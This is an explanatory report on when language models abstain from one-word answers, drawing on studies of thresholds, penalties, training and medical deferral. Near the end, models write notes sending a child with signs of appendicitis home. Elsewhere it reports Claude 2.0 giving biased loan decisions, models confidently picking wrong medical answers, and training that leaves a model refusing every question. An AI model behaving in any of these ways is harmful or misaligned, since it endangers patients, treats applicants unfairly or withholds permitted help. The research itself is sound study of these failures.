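Moon also checked whether the decisions were consistent. As the threshold rises, a model that follows it can only switch from answering to abstaining, so it should never decline a question at 50% and answer it at 75%. Without the "I abstain" line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one did so on 40%. The check assumes that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's confidence in its answer.

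### When the prompt supplies the probability

Even with the "I abstain" line, models may choose badly between answering and abstaining, either because they poorly estimate their chance of being right or because they fail to compare that estimate with the threshold. To tell these causes apart, Moon took 50 questions and showed the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

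Suppose the stated probability is 70%. The model should give the answer at a 50% threshold and abstain at a 90% threshold. If the probability is 40%, it should abstain at both, and if it is 95%, it should answer at both. Let g(c, t) be the probability that the model gives the answer when the stated probability is c and the threshold is t, and let

$$d(c) = g(c, 0.5) - g(c, 0.9)$$

Moon measures how much a model responds to the threshold by taking the average of d at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, where the right decision changes, and subtracting its average at 20%, 40% and 95%, where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small models averaged 0.037.

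The models did somewhat better when Moon removed the question and its answer and left only the numbers. The average rose to 0.182, and the versions of Tulu 3 rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Some of these models can therefore partly apply the rule when given only the numbers, but not when they also see a question and their own answer to it. The test is less conclusive for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own estimate about as much weight as the one in the prompt.

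Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present. But when they answered questions normally, with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model that can compare two probabilities correctly may therefore not do so with its own.

Moon tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters, and only on questions with short factual answers. Model size may affect the result. When the prompt stated only the 75% rule, all 12 small models scored below a program that always abstains, but the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored above it.

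### Larger models decline when they are less confident

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four larger models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They gave 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA four answer options each and required the models to reply with a single number, which is close to the single-word format. The models first had to pick one of the four options. In a second round, they could also choose "5" to abstain, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer.

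GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its first-round token probabilities had shown less confidence. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, question difficulty did little to help predict whether the model would abstain.

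They also altered Gemma's internal activity directly. They measured the average difference in activity between 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate was 66.5% when they lowered confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most, which is evidence that this internal signal causes abstention. But they defined "confident" by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the signal may partly represent an inclination to answer instead of a belief that the answer is right.

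Even if confidence drives abstention, it may not do so well enough to be useful. GPT-4o's results in the two rounds were:

| | No option to abstain | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Wrong | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Abstained | 0% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 63.7% | 69.1% |

Letting GPT-4o say "I do not know" reduced its wrong answers by 22.9 points and its right answers by 33.7 points. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, the option raises the total score only if a mistake loses more than about 1.5 times what a right answer gains. If GPT-4o had declined questions at random, that threshold would have been 1.75 times, so its choices of which questions to decline were only slightly better than random.

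In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told the models to estimate their confidence silently and abstain if it was below a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Unlike Moon's small models, GPT-4o abstained clearly more as the threshold rose. The researchers' fitted model gives the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and abstain:

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

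A model that follows the instruction exactly switches from answering to abstaining when the threshold rises above its confidence. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was more likely to abstain than answer at any threshold above about 46%, even though the rule told it to answer at thresholds below 80%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. It should have answered all of them, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

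Kumaran and colleagues and Moon mostly measure different things. A model can abstain on the questions where it is least confident and still not respond to the threshold, if its cut-off stays the same. GPT-4o's cut-off did change with the threshold, and the model's size may be part of the reason. But Gemma 3 27B is also much larger than most of Moon's models, and with the same prompt it almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%, so the response they report for Gemma depends on that choice of wording.

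### Stating a penalty instead of a threshold

Developers may find it easier to say how serious a mistake is than to name a threshold for abstaining. The model then has to work out the threshold itself, and in published tests models have done worse this way than when given one.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions and told them how many points each outcome was worth. In an extreme case, a right answer and a refusal both scored zero and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6–42% of the time. When the researchers offered the same points in a gamble with no question to answer, the models refused 93–99% of the time. As in Moon's test, the models applied the scoring rule much better on its own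 than alongside a question.

The same failure appears in newer models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty for a mistake from 0.1 to 100 points for ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but abstention hardly changed. The models also stated their confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should be at least 91% sure before it answers. On the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini's choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

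The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for "your best answer". A second version told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but it kept that phrase and made little difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) ran a similar test on 11 leading 2025 models and found that they typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, even at a penalty of 100.

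A reward for abstaining has more effect than a penalty for mistakes. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 70%. When the model abstained, they asked for its best guess anyway, so they could count how many errors the abstentions had prevented.

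| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Errors prevented | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never worth answering | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for wrong answers by 100 barely reduced errors, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 prevented many more. Under the rule in the last row, the model should have declined every question, but it still answered some.

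This seems to conflict with Moon's results, since the threshold in Moon's prompts was also the reward for abstaining, and raising it had little effect. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention at all may matter more than the size of the reward. An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 points is also far smaller than one from 0.4 to 40.

Zong and colleagues did find, as Moon did, that models abstain more when the prompt names a way to abstain. GPT-5 mini answered about 97% of the questions without instructions, but 29% when the prompt asked it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share Llama 3 8B answered fell from 96% to 0.2%.

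The results therefore differ partly because the studies stated the rule for abstaining in different ways. Kumaran and colleagues gave a threshold as a percentage and told the models to compare their confidence with it, and most of the models responded to it without special wording. Wang and colleagues gave only a penalty, and their models hardly responded to it. Kalai and colleagues also stated a percentage in their test of four leading models, and the models abstained more as it rose, but not enough. None of these studies compared the two ways of stating the rule in the same large model, so differences between the models could also explain some of the disagreement.

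These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026. They also give the stakes as numbers, while a real prompt might only mention that a patient takes warfarin. Wu and colleagues don't establish how models respond to risks described in words.

### Splitting the decision into steps

If models can decide whether to take a gamble, but not while also answering a question, a developer can separate the two tasks. Wu and colleagues did this with three prompts in a row. The model answered the question, then estimated how likely its answer was to be correct, then used that estimate to decide whether answering was worth the risk.

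On the MedQA medical exam questions, models gained 1 point for each right answer and lost 8 for each mistake. Splitting the task into three steps across separate prompts raised the six models' average score per question from −0.57 to −0.16. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.16 to 0.48. Refusing every question scores zero, so on average the models still did worse than if they had always refused. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt didn't help. The models calculated the expected score much more often when the last step had its own prompt.

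The method also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning before answering did not remove the need for it. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was low, the method lowered scores slightly because the models still refused some questions that were worth a guess. Wu and colleagues recommend not giving models the option to refuse in that case.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

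A developer can also have a program decide when to abstain, instead of the model. The model gives an answer and a confidence score, and the program replaces the answer with "I do not know" if the score is too low. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. The program can also use different thresholds for "Yes" and "No", whereas the tests above penalized every mistake equally.

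Wang and colleagues applied such a threshold to stated confidence after the fact. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores close to −1. All ten models still scored below zero because their stated confidence was so high that too many wrong answers passed the threshold.

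Correcting the model's confidence first works better. Moon compared the "I abstain" line with a threshold on corrected P(True), basing the correction on results from the same questions.

| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Accuracy on answered questions | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
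| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold scored clearly better at 50%, mainly because it answered far more questions. At 75% the two methods did not clearly differ, and at 90% both scored about the same as always abstaining.

The correction can fail on questions unlike those used to make it. When Moon made it with questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, 29% of the answers passed the 75% threshold, and the model scored worse than if it had always abstained. When Moon made it with PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at a 50% threshold. A pharmacy that corrects its model's confidence on common drugs and then uses the model for rare ones would risk the more dangerous error of accepting too many wrong answers.

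The number of graded answers used for the correction also matters. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B, a 75% threshold scored worse than always abstaining when Moon made the correction with 100 graded answers, but better with 200. Using all 2,540 improved the score only slightly more. Even a small developer could grade a few hundred answers, but P(True) also requires a second request for each question and access to token probabilities.

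### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Models can be trained to make the decision to abstain themselves. Zong and colleagues note that some researchers add a special token for abstaining. Moon instead trained OLMo 3 7B to use the ordinary words "I don't know". The training examples came from 2,276 trivia questions and stated a threshold of either 50% or 90%. The model learned to answer if its corrected confidence was above the threshold and to abstain otherwise.

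The model trained with two thresholds did not learn a general rule. It answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold, which it had seen in training, but only 17% at an unseen 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. Training with four thresholds mostly fixed this, and the model then answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

When "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt, the first trained model answered at least 93% of questions at a 75% threshold, up from 1%. The version trained with four thresholds also went back to answering 93%. A developer who trains a model to abstain with one prompt and then asks for short replies could lose the abstentions without noticing. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at the 75% threshold, which was not used in its training.

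A more direct method is to subtract points for mistakes during reinforcement learning. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They used a different value of L for each copy. The last two columns, calculated from their results, show the total score per 100 questions if each mistake in use loses 1 point or 10.

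| L in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, mistake costs 1 | Score, mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

Of these three copies, the one trained with L = 1 scores best when a mistake loses 1 point, and the one trained with L = 10 scores best when it loses 10. The researchers trained five copies in all, and at two of the five penalties they tried, a copy trained with a different penalty did better than the matching copy. They found the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set they had not used for training.

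These models are more cautious because mistakes were heavily penalized in training, and they still respond only weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt. When the researchers trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the current one each time, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 between the separately trained copies. A hospital that wanted different levels of caution for dosing and appointment times might therefore need two models.

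Mohamadi and colleagues also suggest asking the most cautious copy first and passing each question it doesn't answer to a less cautious one. On the mathematics problems, a chain of four copies got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The copy trained with L = 1 did nearly as well alone, using only one request per question, and would score higher than the chain if 10 points were deducted for each mistake.

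Asking the same model again after it answers "I don't know" can also produce more wrong answers. On logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised one model's share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. A program that automatically retries after an abstention would therefore undo some of the caution that training produced.

### When training teaches a model to decline everything

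A large penalty can make a model abstain too often. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a model trained with L = 20 ended up abstaining on every question. With L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can get stuck in this state. Suppose it answers a question with probability s, which depends on an internal score v through s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training adjusts v in proportion to

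$$s(1 - s)\,\big[\,m - \beta (v - v_0)\,\big]$$

Here m is the average number of points the model earns by answering. Developers commonly add the term with β to keep a model close to its original behavior, in which the score was v₀. If answering loses points on most of the training questions, v falls. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, v can fall even for questions that the model would get right.

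The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms and approaches zero as s does. It is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at s = 0.0001. When s is that small, the reward for answering easy questions has almost no effect, and neither does the anchor that should pull the model back. Meanwhile, the average score rises from below zero to zero, so a developer who watches only that score would see an improvement.

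Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model had to start each reply with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen training questions on which answering everything would lose points, so training on easier questions may not cause a collapse.

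A common training method can also cancel the penalty. It has the model reply several times to each question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose that G − 1 of G replies abstain and earn 0, and the remaining one answers and earns r. The average is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the adjusted reward for the answer is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

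The sign of the result depends on whether the answer was right, but its magnitude no longer depends on the size of r. A mistake that should lose 9 points then counts as much as a right answer that earns 1. Once the model rarely answers a question, training therefore pushes it towards answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of 90%.

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. It earns points for right answers and accurate confidence, and the developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. A single run of this method on the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy on questions the model could mostly answer.

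Mohamadi and colleagues made their own comparison and reached a different conclusion. Whenever the scoring penalized mistakes, their models trained with a penalty scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence, with a threshold applied to that confidence afterwards. The difference may come from how confidence was measured. Che and colleagues used a small added classifier to read it from the model's internal activity, and they did not test whether a model could report it as accurately in words.

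## What happens when such answers feed consequential decisions?

A wrong one-word answer does the most harm when a program acts on it immediately or when the person who receives it can't check it. In medical tests, models have often answered questions they should have declined, so the option to abstain doesn't reliably prevent this harm. When a model does abstain, someone else has to decide the case, and frequent abstentions can leave reviewers with more cases than they can handle. Abstentions can also influence the reviewers' decisions. In one experiment, hospital clinicians left more conditions untreated when the AI deferred to them.

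### Who can catch a mistake

Suppose the prescription checker wrongly answers "Yes" to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. If software releases the prescription automatically, nobody sees the mistake before the patient takes the drug. A pharmacist who sees the answer first could catch it, but the answer includes no dose, source or reasoning for her to check, so she would have to review the prescription from the beginning. A patient at home may only be able to check by calling a pharmacist.

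Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. If the checker blocks a safe prescription, the doctor or the patient will probably complain, but if it approves a dangerous one, the hospital may never connect the patient's bleeding with the checker. A hospital that judges the system by complaints will therefore underestimate how often it makes the more serious error.

People may also become less willing to admit doubt once they see an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. When AI was available, they almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often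 as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people decline more often, but still far less than without AI.

The AI was always wrong in these experiments, so they don't measure whether AI advice helps overall. But they suggest that a wrong "Yes" could stop a pharmacist from acting on her own doubts.

### Medical questions with a missing fact

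In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain when a medical question lacks information a doctor would need. They took about 2,000 questions from the MedQA and AMBOSS question sets and had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important clue from each question. They tested the models on both versions, with and without an option to abstain. The models had to answer with a single token, which is close to the single-word format.

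The table shows four open models on AMBOSS when they could abstain and did not reason in writing first.

| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, clue removed | Wrong, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 45% | 30% |

Removing the clue raised abstention by less than nine percentage points in each of these models. Qwen2.5 7B abstained most, but it also declined to answer more than a third of the complete questions. That may have been sensible, since it got fewer than half of them right when it had to answer. Its abstentions are therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing.

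A missing clue doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Human reviewers looked at 49 of the altered questions and judged that an expert would abstain on 38. The Qwen models answered 33 of those 38 and abstained unnecessarily on only two of the other 11.

The prompt may have contributed to this. The models were told that only one option was correct and that they should make their "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstention. A developer who writes "Answer only Yes, No or I do not know" should avoid adding a line like that.

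### When none of the listed answers is right

Other researchers have removed the correct answer instead of a clue, which is like asking a yes-or-no question whose true answer is "only at a low dose".

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) made every option wrong in half of 500 MedQA questions and told five models that they could abstain. A second prompt added a safety rule requiring models to abstain unless they were "highly confident" in an option. The table shows how often each model still chose an answer when every option was wrong.

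| Model | Ordinary prompt | With safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The results were similar on a set of questions from African medical schools. With the safety rule, four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on questions that still had a correct answer. Grok 3 improved most but also lost more accuracy on those questions. Even with the rule, the models chose a wrong option almost half the time on average.

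Handler and colleagues also tested conversations in which the models could write freely. When a question lacked important information but didn't sound dangerous, the models answered without asking for more in 81% of cases on average. When a question with missing information sounded urgent, they failed to recommend urgent care in only 19%. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.4, one of the five tested models, judged all the replies, including its own. But the difference is large, and it is a concern for questions like the one about ibuprofen, which can sound routine even when a mistake would be serious.

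Newer models seem better at recognizing questions they can't answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition, or ability to judge what they know, needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyzes MetaMedQA, the test behind that argument, using two OpenAI models and 1,373 questions. GPT-4.1-nano recognized 19% of the questions whose correct answer was missing from the list and 26% of those that were unanswerable. GPT-5.5 recognized 68% and 56%, but it still missed many of both kinds, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong.

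The wording of the abstention option also affects how often models choose it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA. They replaced the correct answer with one of three ways to abstain and left three wrong answers. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time when offered it, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. The rate for "I don't know" was no higher than random guessing among the four options would give.

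Guo and colleagues suggest that models prefer options that give them more authority. But "None of the Above" was also a correct statement about the list, while "I don't know" described the model's knowledge, so a model that had ruled out all three answers might reasonably prefer "None of the Above". That explains only part of the result, because in a test that offered both labels, GPT-5.2 still often picked a wrong answer and chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, a developer could test whether a label such as "Neither" or "Not enough information" works better than "I do not know".

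Telling models about the consequences doesn't seem to be enough to make them abstain. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) presented "I abstain" as a safety-critical choice with clinical consequences. Models still rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the possible answers.

Some medical tests for AI models now score abstaining above a confident mistake. In an X-ray test described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, "I don't know" scores zero and a confident mistake loses points. Claude Fable 5 did best on reliable and safe answers, though no model was best overall.

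### Yes or no to a loan or a job

A one-word answer can also hide discrimination. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., Anthropic, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The questions varied the person's age, race and gender, and "Yes" was always the good outcome for that person. In some settings, the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and a lower one for older people.

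Whether a small difference in a model's probabilities changes a decision depends on how close the case is. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.53 for a younger loan applicant and 0.48 for an older one with the same finances. A program that takes the more probable word approves the younger applicant and rejects the older one. If the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.75, both would get the loan, and someone who saw only the one-word answers would find no difference. Developers testing for this kind of bias should therefore compare token probabilities where available and include cases close to the threshold.

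Tamkin and colleagues reduced the differences significantly by stating in the prompt that discrimination is illegal, or by asking the model to think about how to avoid it before deciding. The statement fits easily into a prompt that asks for a single-word answer, but asking the model to think first works only if the format leaves room for reasoning. They tested Claude 2.0, which is now an old model, so a company would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

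### When abstentions outnumber reviewers

Deferral means passing a case to a person when the model declines to answer. It can raise accuracy considerably, but the person has to do the extra work. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), a Google model withheld answers to 45% of MedQA questions and reached 82.5% accuracy on the rest. It answered each question 41 times and withheld its answer when too few of the 41 agreed.

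A 20% abstention rate can already be too high. Suppose a hospital's checker handles 1,200 prescriptions a day and abstains on 240. Two pharmacists review those cases for eight hours each, at five minutes per case, so together they can finish 192. The other 48 wait until the next day, and after five days the queue has grown to 240. The highest abstention rate they can handle is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{minutes available per reviewer}}{\text{cases} \times \text{minutes per review}} = \frac{2 \times 480}{1200 \times 5} = 16\%$$

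The pharmacists could review all 240 cases by spending four minutes on each, but these are the hardest ones for the model, and rushing them could cause the errors that deferral is meant to prevent.

A developer can limit in advance how often a system defers to people. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, did this for a system that decides whether wildlife photos contain an animal. The system defers when its score for "animal" falls between two thresholds. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest combined accuracy of people and AI without exceeding a set deferral rate. At a rate of 1%, people would review about 1,000 of 109,000 photos a month, which would take at most three hours.

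Bondi and colleagues compare this with 302 hours for reviewing every photo. That figure assumes ten seconds per photo, although they estimate that easy ones take only one second. At one second each, the whole set would take about 30 hours, so there is still a saving, but it is much smaller than it appears.

When reviewers can't check every uncertain case, the least certain ones aren't always the most important to review. Suppose that, under the rule described earlier, wrongly approving ibuprofen counts as 100 units of harm and wrongly refusing it as 10. If the probability that it is safe is 50%, the checker can answer "No" with an expected harm of 5. If the probability is 90%, the expected harm is 9 for "No" and 10 for "Yes". A pharmacist therefore prevents more harm by reviewing the 90% case.

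The developer can reduce abstentions by raising the penalty that the rule assigns to each one. A higher penalty is justified when the queue is full, because each added case delays another. At a penalty of 4, the checker abstains when the probability that ibuprofen is safe is between 40% and 96%. At a penalty of 6, it abstains only between 60% and 94%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital can raise the penalty until the pharmacists can review all the abstentions in a day.

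Some abstentions can be resolved without a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information about a patient from passing the case to a clinician. If 80 of the 240 prescriptions lack only a dose that is already on file, software could add the dose and ask the model again. If that settled all 80, the pharmacists would have 160 cases left, which they can finish. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues propose another automated step, which checks an answer against a structured medical reference only when the model abstains. Such a step should add information, because asking a model again without it can bring back wrong answers.

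### Some groups may benefit less

Abstaining can raise average accuracy while making the system less fair. In this invented example, a model answers a question about each person in two groups of 100, then abstains whenever its confidence is low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the model answers everyone | 90 of 100 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Answered when it can abstain | 80 | 50 |
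| Right among those answers | 76 (95%) | 33 (66%) |

The option to abstain raises the combined accuracy for both groups from 80% to 84%, but it widens the accuracy gap between them from 20 points to 29 and makes answers about Group B less reliable than before. Half of Group B also has to wait for a person to decide, compared with a fifth of Group A.

This can happen when a model learns a rule that holds for most people and applies it with high confidence to the exceptions. For example, a model that learned about drug safety mainly from cases of healthy adults might assign high confidence to the wrong answer that a painkiller is safe for someone with kidney disease. A confidence threshold would keep that answer while removing others with lower confidence.

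Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. They call this "an insidious failure mode" because average accuracy generally improves. They also found that abstention can work well when a model is equally accurate for each group without abstaining. A developer can therefore get an early warning by forcing the model to answer every test question and comparing accuracy by group.

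The remedy that Jones and colleagues used, according to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), is a training method called group distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. This method instead looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average error in whichever group is doing worst:

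$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \text{error}_i(\theta)$$

In the formula, g is a group and n_g is the number of training examples in it. The method requires access to training, and this version also requires a group label for each example. A company that rents a finished language model can't use the method, but it can measure accuracy and coverage for each group and send more cases from the worst-served group to people. These results come from classifiers, so a developer would have to check whether a language model's "I do not know" has the same effect.

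### How people respond to an abstention

Calculations about deferral often assume that people decide a deferred case as they would have without AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people, who each looked at 80 photos that the wildlife system had deferred. Each photo came with one of four messages. The last two figures in the table are estimates from the published averages.

| Message | People's accuracy |
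|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI deferred, with its prediction | about 59% |
| The AI's prediction only | about 56% |

Telling people only that the AI had deferred gave the best results, perhaps because they realized the photo was difficult and looked more carefully. Adding the AI's prediction removed most of the benefit. When the prediction was wrong and appeared alone, accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen photos on which the AI was right half the time, so its predictions were of little use. In cases like these, it is better for a model to answer only "I do not know" than to add a likely answer.

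In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less favorable effect in medicine. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem that can have several causes at once. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and six with it. The AI scored each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the AI's wrong scores and a few of its correct ones.

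For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its score. Hiding the score recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat a condition significantly more often than they had without AI, especially if they had not used AI in practice before. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

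The clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The three cases without AI always came first, which could also have affected the result. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score, but a real system would let some through, so it would probably protect clinicians less well.

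Whether people accept an AI's advice also depends on how they see their own expertise. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random, and the quality of the advice was the same in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgment. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less.

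If the same checker occasionally abstains, a pharmacist might therefore become more willing to accept a correct warning, while a patient might trust that warning less. No experiment here tested this with one-word answers about drugs, so a hospital would have to run a trial with its own staff and patients to find out.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations can expose mistakes that a single word would hide. Handler and colleagues describe a request that models write notes sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics despite clear signs of appendicitis, which can require emergency surgery. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A doctor could notice that contradiction in the notes, but not in a one-word "Yes" to "Can this child go home?"

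But explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) tested explanations that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray behind the AI's prediction. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

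Long explanations also take effort to read. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of three radiology departments, two of which stopped using the AI's input because evaluating it was too demanding. A pharmacist with five minutes per case may not read three paragraphs about each one.

These findings support a ban on long arguments more than a ban on all explanation. A pharmacist can check "No, the dose is 240 mg and the limit is 210 mg" in seconds, whereas a fluent argument about how the drug works may increase their trust without helping them check the answer. A developer could have the model do the calculation first, then send the one-word answer to the program and the two numbers to the pharmacist. The experiments above didn't test explanations this short, so it isn't certain that they would reduce misplaced trust.

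### The legal duty to explain in the EU

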